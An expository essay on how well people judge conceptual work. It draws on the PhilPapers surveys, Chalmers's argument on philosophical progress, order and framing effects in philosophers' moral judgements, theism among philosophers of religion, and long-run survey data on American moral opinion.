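# How well people judge conceptual work: the record in philosophy, ethics, religion, politics and futurism compared with empirical science

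## What professional philosophers believed in 2009 and 2020

Conceptual work is work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because neither an experiment nor a formal proof can check it at the time. Philosophical theories, political strategies and forecasts about the distant future are common examples. People's record of judging such work shows whether argument has brought them closer to agreement and how well expert judges agree with each other. Where the answer later became known, it also shows how often they were right.

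Most of philosophy is conceptual work, because no experiment or proof can settle questions such as whether we have free will. If argument alone can bring trained people to the same answer, philosophy departments are an obvious place to look for such agreement. Writers on disagreement in philosophy long relied on anecdote, but in 2009 and 2020 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession's views in the PhilPapers Surveys.

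### How the surveys worked

In November 2009 Bourget and Chalmers sent 30 questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. Most of the departments were strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. About 47% (931 people) replied. Each question offered two to four named answers ("God: theism or atheism?"). Respondents could accept one, lean toward one, or choose an "other" reply, such as that the question was too ambiguous, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they did not know the issue well enough.

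The follow-up survey ran for a month from mid-October 2020. Its target group was much larger, with 7,685 philosophers drawn from regular faculty in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The survey kept the 30 old questions unchanged and had 100 in total. Everyone was asked the same 40, and each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of respondents, though respondents could choose to answer the remaining questions too.

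Bourget and Chalmers also checked who had replied. Men were more likely to respond than women, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than historians of philosophy. Reweighting for gender and specialism changed few results by more than three points. Other differences between respondents and non-respondents are harder to correct for. Four-fifths of the respondents called themselves analytic, so the results describe that tradition best.

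### What they answered

In 2009 the only view with more than 80% support was non-skeptical realism about the external world (82%), roughly the view that there is a world outside the mind and that people can know about it. Atheism, scientific realism and the existence of a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) each passed 70%, and three more views passed 60%. On the other 23 questions the leading view had less than 60%.

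The 2020 answers look much the same as those from 2009. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes fix everything they do. 18.8% chose libertarianism, the view that people are free and that earlier causes therefore don't fix everything they do, and 11.2% said there is no free will. On God, 66.9% chose atheism and 18.9% theism, though most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists. On the mind, 51.9% chose physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32.1% rejected it.

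In normative ethics, the theory of what makes acts right, respondents could endorse more than one answer, and many did. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, drew 37.0%, deontology, which starts from duties and constraints, drew 32.1%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes alone, drew 30.6%. Of everyone who answered the question, 25.0% endorsed only virtue ethics, 19.7% only deontology and 21.4% only consequentialism.

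Philosophers split nearly into thirds on Newcomb's problem. A player must take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the player to take both. The player knows all this. Taking both boxes was favored by 39.0% and taking only the closed box by 31.2%, while 30.2% fell under "other". These percentages exclude the around 700 of 1,785 respondents who skipped the question or said they did not know it well enough.

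One way to compare such splits is to calculate the chance that two respondents drawn at random gave the same answer, which is the sum of the squared shares. For Newcomb's problem it is 0.312² + 0.390² + 0.302², or about 0.34. An even three-way split would give 0.33, so two philosophers agree on Newcomb's problem hardly more often than if each had picked one of the three replies at random. For the question about the external world, the chance is about 0.65.

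The index is flawed because it treats "other" as one view, so a philosopher who finds the question confused counts as agreeing with one who is agnostic. If no two "other" replies count as a match, the index drops to 0.25 for Newcomb's problem but hardly changes for the external world (0.64). The real level of agreement lies between the figures these two methods give.

### What changed in eleven years

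Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the headline figures of the 2009 and 2020 surveys. The 2020 survey covered a broader population, its form made it easier to endorse several answers, and its main percentages leave out people who skipped a question, whom the 2009 figures counted under "other". The headline figures therefore give no ground for concluding that atheism lost six points or that virtue ethics overtook its rivals.

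To measure change since 2009, they used the 2020 answers from about 100 departments chosen by criteria much like those of 2009. In these departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers had completed the survey. They counted an answer only if a respondent endorsed it alone, and put everyone else under "other". Support for atheism rose slightly, and support for virtue ethics was 18.2% in both years.

| Question | Leading named answer | Share, 2009 → 2020 | Index, "other" as one answer | Index, no two "others" alike |
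|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-skeptical realism | 81.6% → 83.2% | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% → 74.2% | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.1% → 62.8% | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5% → 57.4% | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9% → 22.5% | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | 31.4% → 31.2% | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

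Compatibilism made the largest gain in the table, at just under four points. With samples of this size, chance could produce a shift of two or three points, and the response rate fell from 47% to 27% between the surveys, so the other changes are weak evidence that opinion shifted. The agreement index can also mislead. In normative ethics, agreement rose slightly if "other" is counted as a position, but only because its share grew from 32.3% to 38.0%, and agreement fell if "other" is not counted that way.

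Opinion shifted more on some less famous questions. Bourget and Chalmers measure these shifts by "swing". They subtract the average share of all the named answers to a question from one answer's share, then see how the difference changed. (If 50% choose X and 30% choose Y, then X stands at +10 and Y at −10.) Invariantism, the view that the standards for "knowing" something are the same in every conversation, had the biggest swing, at −7.5. Its rival, contextualism, gained 5.1. Non-classical logic gained 6.7. The Humean view that laws of nature are only regularities in what happens gained 4.3, as did belief in a priori knowledge.

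Several of these swings came more from one side losing support than from the other gaining it. Support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%, while classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8% and "other" grew by ten points. The Humean share slipped from 24.7% to 24.4%, but the non-Humean share fell far more. The new form may explain part of this, since it made endorsing two answers easy and people who did so were counted under "other". The leading view changed in two cases. Subjective views of aesthetic value passed objective ones, and externalism about moral motivation (the view that a person can judge an act right without being motivated to do it) passed internalism. All four positions had less than 40% in 2020.

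Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of philosophers who were in the 2009 target group and responded to both surveys. Most swings in this group were under two points, which they read as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. That inference is a bit hasty, because the totals would also barely change if many philosophers changed their minds in opposite directions. The totals do rule out a general movement toward the leading views. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton note in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that among these repeat respondents, the largest gain for an answer that already led was 2.1 points, for the psychological view of personal identity.

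Between 2009 and 2020, belief in a priori knowledge rose in the surveyed departments but fell slightly among the philosophers who answered both surveys. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference between departments and individuals to younger faculty who had not taken the first survey. A field's opinion can therefore shift as new people join, even if no existing member is persuaded.

### Chalmers's argument

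Two surveys eleven years apart cannot show what argument achieves in philosophy over a century or two. Chalmers (2014) tried to address the longer run in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, starting from Peter van Inwagen's 2004 claim that disagreement in philosophy is "pervasive and irresoluble". Van Inwagen granted that there is similar disagreement at the frontier of particle physics. But physicists have a large body of settled theory behind that frontier, whereas he thought nearly all of philosophy was frontier. The exceptions he allowed were negative theses, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

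Chalmers has no doubt that philosophy makes some progress, but he asks whether it makes as much as the hard sciences do. He uses one measure of progress, collective convergence to the truth. Collective convergence on an answer is the increase in agreement on it over a period. He counts only "big" questions, meaning those that the field's own members regarded as big at the start of the period. This is sensible because disagreement is part of what makes a question big today, so a list of today's big questions would make any field look bad. Convergence is "large" if it matches what mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology achieved on their own big questions over the same years.

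His argument then has two premises.

1. Philosophers have not converged on a large scale on the big questions of philosophy.
2. If they have not converged on a large scale on any answers, they have not converged on a large scale on the true ones.

It follows that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth in philosophy. The second premise could be false, even though it sounds like a tautology, because "large" means "as large as in science". Scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers moved slightly toward the truth. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, and his argument requires only that a scientific consensus is at least as likely to be true as a philosophical one.

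Chalmers's argument therefore depends almost entirely on its first premise, for which he has two pieces of evidence. One is the 2009 survey. He counts eight of its questions as big questions of the past (the external world, free will, God, knowledge, meta-ethics, metaphilosophy, mind and normative ethics), and a view passes 60% on only two of them. But a single survey can't show whether views have converged over time. Chalmers acknowledges that measuring this properly would have required polls of philosophers, chemists and biologists in 1809 and 1909, and he predicts what such polls would have found. He also guesses, on an optimistic reading, that 10 to 20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809, mostly because of a major shift toward atheism and minor ones such as that toward physicalism.

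The other piece of evidence does cover a century. In 1900 David Hilbert posed 23 problems for mathematics. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved around ten, with universal consensus on the solutions, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and have come close on almost none.

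The contrast is striking, but the two sets of problems are poorly matched. Hilbert was setting tasks for researchers and picked problems he hoped they could solve. Russell was introducing general readers to puzzles that had already lasted for centuries, which comes close to selecting for problems that are hard to solve. Mathematics is also the most favourable comparison available, because a proof can settle a question for good. For physics, chemistry and biology, Chalmers offers only his expectation that a similar list would show a similar pattern. A fairer test would trace what became of the questions that filled the philosophy journals in 1912, and his critics focus on this point.

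### Small claims and forgotten questions

Philosophers may agree about things the surveys didn't ask about. In *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, Frances describes three kinds of agreement. Reasons claims say that there is a serious argument for or against a position, for example that the General Theory of Relativity poses a problem for presentism, the view that only the present exists. Basic claims are so familiar to philosophers that they no longer notice them, such as that knowledge requires truth and that a belief can be reasonable but false. Conditional claims say what follows if some rival view is ruled out. Frances thinks a couple of dozen specialists could list thousands of Reasons claims, and Daily Nous, on its page *progress in philosophy*, reports a list of 200 facts that he says virtually all philosophers know and other people don't.

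Bourget and Chalmers looked for live issues to include in their surveys, so they found disagreement. When they widened the list of questions in 2020, they also found some near-unanimity. For example, 95.1% said that some adult humans are conscious, and only two respondents rejected this.

But Frances's rates of agreement, often 90% or more, are his own estimates, and the conditional claims look doubtful. In one of his examples, a consequentialist who has already ruled out deontology accepts that if consequentialism is false, virtue ethics is true. The third of philosophers who lean toward deontology would be unlikely to agree. Frances acknowledges the problem and says that such claims need many conditions in the "if" clause to win wide agreement.

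The standard example of a settled negative thesis in philosophy, that knowledge is not justified true belief, is less settled than those who cite it suppose. Van Inwagen, Chalmers and many others describe it as a consensus. But in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 23.6% of those who answered the question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned toward "justified true belief". Some of them may have meant an analysis that adds a further condition, although the list offered "other analysis" for that. If agreement is weaker than supposed even here, the claims on longer lists that no survey has tested deserve some caution.

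Frances also doubts that science is so different. He says a team of physicists could easily write down thirty physics questions on which physicists disagree as much as philosophers did in 2009. There is some evidence that scientists see disagreement in their own fields. Dellsén and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which astrophysicists judged on average that there was "some" disagreement about the physics of cosmic rays. But this doesn't work as an objection to Chalmers, because he measures what became of old questions, not how contested the current ones are.

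Frances concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that preoccupied philosophers in 1915, and that philosophers in 1915 did no better with the questions of 1815. The parallel claim is clearly false in astronomy, physics, chemistry and biology. Because Frances set out to defend philosophical progress, his concession is probably the best support for the first premise.

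Daniel Stoljar would not make the concession. In *Philosophy*, an essay for Oxford University Press, he distinguishes philosophy's lasting topics from the changing questions philosophers ask about them. The mind's relation to the body is one such topic. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine raised a question close to it when he asked how linguistic meaning is possible if behaviour must determine what people mean but does not. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have since rejected the behaviourism behind the claim that behaviour must determine meaning, so Quine's puzzle no longer arises.

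His other example comes from the philosophy of history of the same period. William Dray and others asked how one historical event can cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and later writers developed accounts of causation that depend less on laws. In both cases philosophers moved on to new questions about the same topic, so they seemed to have made no progress. Stoljar argued in a 2017 book that philosophers have converged considerably on the earlier big questions, and that this is hard to see because the problems that replaced them often have the same names.

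If he is right, both of Chalmers's examples lose some of their force, since "physicalism or non-physicalism?" and the chapters of Russell's book are closer to topics than to questions. Their disagreement therefore depends mainly on how finely to divide questions, which has no obvious neutral answer. Every field solves problems all the time if its questions are narrow enough, but even physicists are still working on a question as broad as what matter is.

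Stoljar picked two questions that were solved, which doesn't show what share of philosophical questions get solved. Nobody seems to have taken a list of the questions of 1960, made before their outcomes were known, and counted how many were solved, as one can with Hilbert's problems. Both of his solutions also work by dropping an assumption, and van Inwagen and Chalmers had already allowed that philosophy produces negative results of this kind. Some questions that philosophers did settle now belong to physics, logic or linguistics, which makes it hard to assign credit.

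### Progress without agreement

Dellsén and colleagues set aside how much philosophers disagree and ask why disagreement would imply a lack of progress. They identify two arguments. The first is that a philosopher who learns that equally able colleagues reject her view loses her justification for it, and that a field without justified answers has not progressed. The second is that a divided field has no collective answer, and that a field without one has not progressed. They are willing to grant the first step of each argument, but they deny that progress requires either justified answers or a collective answer.

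They argue that a field can make progress even if its members aren't justified in trusting their results. Members of a young science with a dismal record of failed theories have little right to trust their latest theory, but if it is correct, they have surely made progress. The second argument is against requiring a collective answer. If a field counted as having one at 80% agreement, it would be odd to call a rise from 75% to 85% progress but not a rise from 65% to 75%.

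This second reply is a weaker objection to Chalmers than it seems. He treats convergence as a matter of degree, so he can count both rises toward it, and he says that convergence is one of several forms of progress. He thinks philosophers also understand the issues better than they did and have better arguments.

Dellsén and colleagues also sketch positive accounts of progress. On one, a field makes progress when its experts' answers get closer to the truth on average. If everyone holds a poor theory and half of them then move to a better one, the field has advanced even though agreement has fallen (the index drops from 1 to 0.5). On another, a field makes progress when published work puts others in a position to understand more, even if most experts reject that work.

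The example is plausible. History must contain many such moments, since a new truth usually starts with a minority. But whoever describes one has to know which theory is better, and in philosophy no one can look that up. Dellsén and colleagues accept that, with certain patterns of disagreement, people will often be unable to tell which developments were progress and how much. Disagreement then threatens people's ability to judge philosophical work more than it threatens the work itself. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks an individual may know the answer to a big question through a good argument that her peers reject, but a community that is split over the answer cannot be said to know it.

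Philosophers are fairly optimistic about progress in their field. When Bourget and Chalmers asked them in 2020 whether there is any philosophical progress, 3.8% said none, 46.6% a little and 41.7% a lot. People who have made a career in philosophy are not neutral judges of it, and the question didn't define "progress", so a respondent could answer "a lot" and still accept Chalmers's whole argument. Many may also see nothing wrong with lasting disagreement, since 70.2% said on another question in the same survey that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

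## How philosophers judge thought experiments and arguments about God

Surveys like these show what views philosophers hold, but little about how reliably they judge the considerations behind those views. Many philosophical arguments rest on a thought experiment, an imagined case used to test a principle against people's judgements about the case. If training makes such judgements steadier, lasting disagreement may be due to hard questions rather than poor judges. Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical judgement with the methods of psychology, have tested whether it does by giving professional philosophers and other people the same cases and varying something that shouldn't matter.

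### Trolleys in two orders

The best-known cases are the trolley problems of Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, she can save the five only by pushing a heavy person into the trolley's path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but many people think pushing is worse. One possible reason is the Doctrine of Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 63.4% of philosophers said one ought to divert the trolley and only 22.0% said one ought to push.

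The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed cases of this kind to philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. They varied the order of the cases to see whether philosophers' judgements would shift less than other people's (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*). Cushman and Greene (2011), who described the study before its publication, put the number of philosophers at about 280, all with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy.

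The order of the cases affected every group's ratings. People who saw Push first tended to rate it badly and then lowered their rating of Switch to match. People who saw Switch first often didn't raise their rating of Push. As a result, 73% of philosophers rated the two actions the same when Push came first, but only 54% did when Switch came first (Schwitzgebel 2011). The gap was slightly smaller for the other groups and largest for 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a competence or specialization in ethics, though chance could easily explain these differences between groups. Pairs of cases about moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree or hits a girl) and about acting versus failing to act gave similar results.

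The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Later in the questionnaire, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. This result was more worrying because philosophers use principles to correct their reactions to cases, and here they seemed to choose a principle to fit reactions that the experimenters had manipulated.

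### Wording, reflection and expertise

In a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. They recruited 497 philosophers, 94% of them with doctorates in philosophy, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to reflect on each case by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

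The study also tested the effect of wording, using a method that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Some participants read that a disease would kill 800 people unless someone acted. Program A would save 200 of them, while Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same kind of choice described by how many people would die. The table gives the results for the scenario participants saw first, along with the trolley results from 2012.

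| Answer | Group | First version | Second version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating for Switch and Push (2012) | | *Switch first* | *Push first* | |
| | People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| | Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| | Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| | Philosophers with an ethics background | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Chose the gamble (2015) | | *"Saved"* | *"Die"* | |
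| | Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 |
| | Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |

The order effect also appeared again in 2015. Across all participants, 24% rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. Both shares are much lower than in 2012, but the 21-point gap is about the same size.

Reflection raised the median time spent on the first trolley case from 49 to 98 seconds and cut the share of people who rated the two cases the same from 54% to 39%. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order or wording. This is evidence against the idea that philosophers answered carelessly and would have been consistent if they had slowed down a bit. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a philosopher spends months on a case and then defends her verdict to critics.

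Philosophers with more expertise were not detectably less affected by order either. This was true of the 77% who said they already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect, the 40% who said they had a stable opinion about them, and the 20% who claimed expertise. Professors specializing in ethics shifted more than the other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them in the comparison, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution. One of their analyses found weak evidence that order affected philosophers as a whole slightly less than other academics. The data therefore rule out a large advantage for philosophers but not a small one.

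The result about principles did not replicate in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of 2012, which is too few to refute the earlier finding. But the evidence that order affects philosophers' principles is now much weaker than the evidence that it affects their verdicts on cases.

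### How much error this implies

A gap of 19 points means that at least about 19% of philosophers would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. If the question has a correct answer, these philosophers would get it wrong in one of the two orders. Most of the others might give the same answer in either order, but that answer could still be wrong.

Schwitzgebel (2015) points out that even a 20% chance that a judgement is unstable is worrying when an argument combines several ideas. If an argument needs three such judgements and their instabilities are independent, the chance that all three are stable is 0.8³, or about 51%.

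The disease case has the largest gap, but it is harder to interpret. A quarter of 800 is 200, so both programs save the same number of people on average. Someone who cares only about that average has no reason to prefer either program, so being swayed by the wording is not a serious failing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss another defence, that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. They reply that the wording should then have influenced both scenarios equally. But answers to the second scenario were closer to an even split, which suggests that people were trying to stay consistent with their first answer.

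Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that a participant may learn something from the first case that properly affects her view of the second. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that many experts learned anything relevant about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. He adds that participants gave their opinion of the Doctrine of Double Effect after seeing both cases, so learning along the way can't explain the effect on that answer. The follow-up study did not find that effect again, which weakens his second point.

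Regina Rini finds it puzzling that the order of the cases affected philosophers' answers. Philosophers with settled views on trolleys should remember their answers, and order can't change what they remember. Peter Singer, for example, has written for decades about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child nearby while giving nothing to distant poor people, so he would not work out a new answer if someone asked him. Rini concludes that the philosophers whose answers shifted may have had no settled view, which would do little harm if they don't build theories on such cases.

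Schwitzgebel answers that philosophers who called their opinions stable shifted as much as the rest. Rini doubts that this settles the question, since people may not like to call their professional opinions unstable. She would rather test philosophers who use particular intuitions in their work and believe them reliable, which would be a better test than asking philosophers how stable their opinions are. Schwitzgebel himself would not expect an order effect in the few people who have published repeatedly on trolley problems.

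### The evidence for expertise

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for a wider range of biases, using five scenarios with two versions each. In one scenario, Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should do something that would result in the five "being saved", and others rated the claim that he should do something that would result in the fisherman "being killed".

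Wording influenced both groups across the five scenarios. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not significant. When each scenario was considered separately, wording had a significant effect on philosophers only in the saved-or-die scenario by the stricter test, while laypeople were also affected by the wording of the shark story. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a real advantage for the philosophers in some cases.

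This finding is shaky, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both. Wiegmann also acknowledges that correcting for the testing of several scenarios would remove the shark result. Their study found no sign of actor-observer bias, a tendency to judge one's own acts differently from other people's, which Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had reported in philosophers in 2013. Horvath and Wiegmann's main reason for scepticism is practical, since nobody can tell without testing in which cases philosophers will do better.

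*Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (Knobe, 2019) cites 30 studies in which a pattern of judgement found in one group also appeared in others. This is a good reply to the worry that philosophers merely report the intuitions of their own culture or class, but it does little to answer Schwitzgebel and Cushman, because everyone can share the same bias. For example, the effect of wording outcomes as "saved" or "die" is very similar in philosophers and other academics.

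In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Florian Cova and many colleagues repeated 40 studies from the field and replicated the original result in roughly 70% of them, a much higher rate than psychology had in a similar project. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole literature as false positives. But most of those studies changed what happens in a case, and used ordinary participants. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study is more direct evidence about order effects in philosophers, and it confirmed one of their two main findings.

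Philosophers do perform better than other people on some other tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups such as schoolteachers. Perhaps training improves how people reason from premises to conclusions more than it improves the judgments about cases that they use as premises.

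One possible reason is that philosophers get too little feedback. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued that expertise in other fields depends on conditions that philosophers lack. A chess player finds out within hours that a move was bad, but a philosopher gets no such correction if her verdict on Push is wrong. *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status of Philosophical Expertise* disputes drawing conclusions about philosophers from studies of other experts. The experiments on order and wording don't rely on that comparison because they test philosophers directly, and for these few cases they find little or no benefit from training.

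### Rating the arguments about God

Philosophers have refined the arguments about God for centuries, and many care deeply about the answer, whereas people can judge a trolley case in a minute and few have much at stake in it. In *How Do Philosophers Evaluate Natural Theological Arguments?* (2016), Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt asked about 800 philosophers, including graduate students, to rate the strength of well-known arguments for and against God's existence. Theists rated the arguments for God as stronger, and the arguments against as weaker, than atheists and agnostics did.

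Two opposite explanations fit this pattern. People may believe in God because they find the arguments strong, or they may find the arguments strong because they believe. Even the second can be rational. An atheist who meets a valid argument for God has to reject one of its premises, and the surer she is of her atheism, the more reason she has to think one is false. But this can't be the whole explanation, since someone can reject a conclusion and still see that an argument for it is strong.

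Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, suspects a worse problem, myside bias, which is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. She describes a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing. Smith also cites evidence that intelligence doesn't protect people from this bias. This research is about people in general, and she assumes that philosophers are like them. De Cruz and De Smedt's ratings fit her suspicion, but they would look much the same if people held their beliefs because the arguments had persuaded them.

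### Why so many philosophers of religion are theists

In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 34 of the 47 specialists in the philosophy of religion (72%) accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with about 12% of the other 884 respondents. If ratings depended only on the quality of the arguments, one might expect the specialists to have the most reliable view, because they know the arguments best.

In her paper, Smith suggests thinking about this split by starting from Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers. If members judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 101 members who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, that falls to 16%.

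Most specialists are theists and most other philosophers are atheists, so one of these majorities is wrong. At least one group therefore probably fails Condorcet's conditions, and we can't use the theorem to work out which. Smith's own, more general conclusion is that, because of myside bias, we lack good reason to believe that philosophers are right more often than chance on many questions, so their agreement is weak evidence of the truth. She doesn't claim that they are wrong more often than chance, and she allows that they may do well on some questions.

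One explanation for the high share of theists among specialists is selection, since believers have more reason than atheists to spend a career on God. Another is persuasion, since close study of the arguments may tend to produce belief. De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about this. Many had been believers before they entered the field, and among those who had changed their minds, more had moved away from theism than toward it. Her respondents were volunteers recalling their own past, so this isn't strong evidence, but it favours selection over persuasion.

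The 72% can't serve as a measure of the arguments' strength, because most of the specialists may have held the view before they studied the arguments. This selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. Their colleagues may reject theism without knowing the best arguments for it, and atheists who find the subject pointless opt out of the group whose opinion would count as expert.

The third explanation is bias, which could also keep believers from changing their minds once they have entered the field. In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013), Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols complain that work in the field is too partisan, polemical and narrow, and that philosophers too often judge it by religious standards. They blame loyalty to religious groups and cognitive biases, and they think the emotional side of religion makes those biases worse. Their evidence is mostly general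 psychology and their own reading of the field, so it shows that bias is likely but not how much of the theism it explains. Atheists have loyalties too, and the PhilPapers figures don't show that the other 884 respondents were more impartial.

### Belief outside philosophy

Opinion about religion has changed considerably more among the public than among philosophers. The Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study found that 78% of American adults called themselves Christian in 2007 and 62% in 2023–24, while the share with no religion rose from 16% to 29%. Belief has fallen less than affiliation, since 83% still said in 2023–24 that they believed in God or a universal spirit.

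Religious affiliation worldwide has not moved in one direction. Pew estimates that between 2010 and 2020 the Christian share of the world's population fell by 1.8 points to 28.8%, while the Muslim share rose by 1.8 points to 25.6% and the share with no religion rose by 0.9 points to 24.2%. Pew attributes the Muslim increase mainly to a younger population and higher birth rates, which don't depend on whose arguments are better.

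In rich countries, much of the decline in religion comes from one generation replacing another. In Pew's latest American study, 46% of the youngest adults were Christian, compared with 80% of the oldest. David Voas and Alasdair Crockett found in *Religion in Britain* (2005) that two religious parents had only about an even chance of passing on their religion, while two non-religious parents nearly always passed on their lack of it. At those rates, religion declines from one generation to the next even if no adult changes their mind.

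Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) that people who grow up safe from poverty, disease and early death feel less need for religion. They show that richer and more secure societies tend to be less religious. But such societies also differ in other ways, such as education and family size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of security. The United States has also long been more religious than you would expect from its wealth.

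Arguments may still play a part. When Pew asked Americans who had left their childhood religion why they now had none, about half mentioned a lack of belief, and some of them cited science or a lack of evidence. People may be wrong about why they changed their minds. But the figures on upbringing could also understate the influence of argument, because a parent who gives up religion after reading a persuasive book may raise nonreligious children who never read it.

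## Moral opinion since the 1970s and what arguments did to it

Much of the decline in religious belief comes from upbringing and generational turnover, so it is hard to tell what argument contributed. The effect of argument should be easier to see in moral opinion, because the majority view on a few questions has reversed within decades while people argued about them in public.

### Fifty years of one question

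One of the longest series comes from the General Social Survey (variable name *homosex*). Since 1973 interviewers have asked American adults whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all.

| Year | Always wrong | Not wrong at all | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 73% | 11% | 0.55 |
| 1980 | 74% | 14% | 0.57 |
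| 1990 | 76% | 13% | 0.60 |
| 2000 | 59% | 29% | 0.44 |
| 2010 | 46% | 43% | 0.39 |
| 2021 | 27% | 61% | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 29% | 61% | 0.46 |

The shares up to 2021 come from Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022). The 2022 shares and the index are calculated from the survey's raw counts. The index is again the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer.

American opinion on same-sex relations hardly moved for seventeen years and then changed quickly. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 13% in 1990 to 22% in 1993, and is now a clear majority. The change is large, but it isn't convergence, because two Americans were less likely to agree on the question in 2022 than in 1990. The new majority was smaller than the old consensus. Agreement has to fall for a while whenever a new view displaces a dominant one, and it has risen since 2010, so the country could be partway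 to a new consensus.

Recent Gallup polls (2026) make that less certain. The share of Americans who find same-sex relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% in 2023 and has stayed near that level since. Gallup attributes most of the recent decline on such issues to falling support among Republicans.

### Changed minds and new generations

Downey (2023) stresses that older Americans who disapprove are dying and younger ones who don't are replacing them. He thought the trend could reverse only if some large and lasting influence convinced the young that they were mistaken. The drop Gallup recorded is much smaller than such a reversal, but seven points in a year is too fast for generational replacement, so some people must have changed their answers.

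Newcomers to the adult population alone cannot explain the rise in the 1990s either. Roughly a fifth of adults in 2000 had been too young for the survey in 1990 or had not yet moved to the country. If nobody else had changed their mind, about nine in ten of these newcomers would have had to answer "not wrong at all" to lift the total from 13% to 29%, and the share of young Americans who gave that answer in 2000 was far lower.

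Lasting changes of mind seem to be unusual, though. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared the view that people update their opinions as they meet new information with the view that they form dispositions early in life and their later answers only vary around them. Three interviews with the same person help to tell these apart. Someone who changes her answer between the first and second interviews should keep the new answer in the third if she has updated, but if her disposition is settled, she is as likely to go back to the old answer as to keep the new one.

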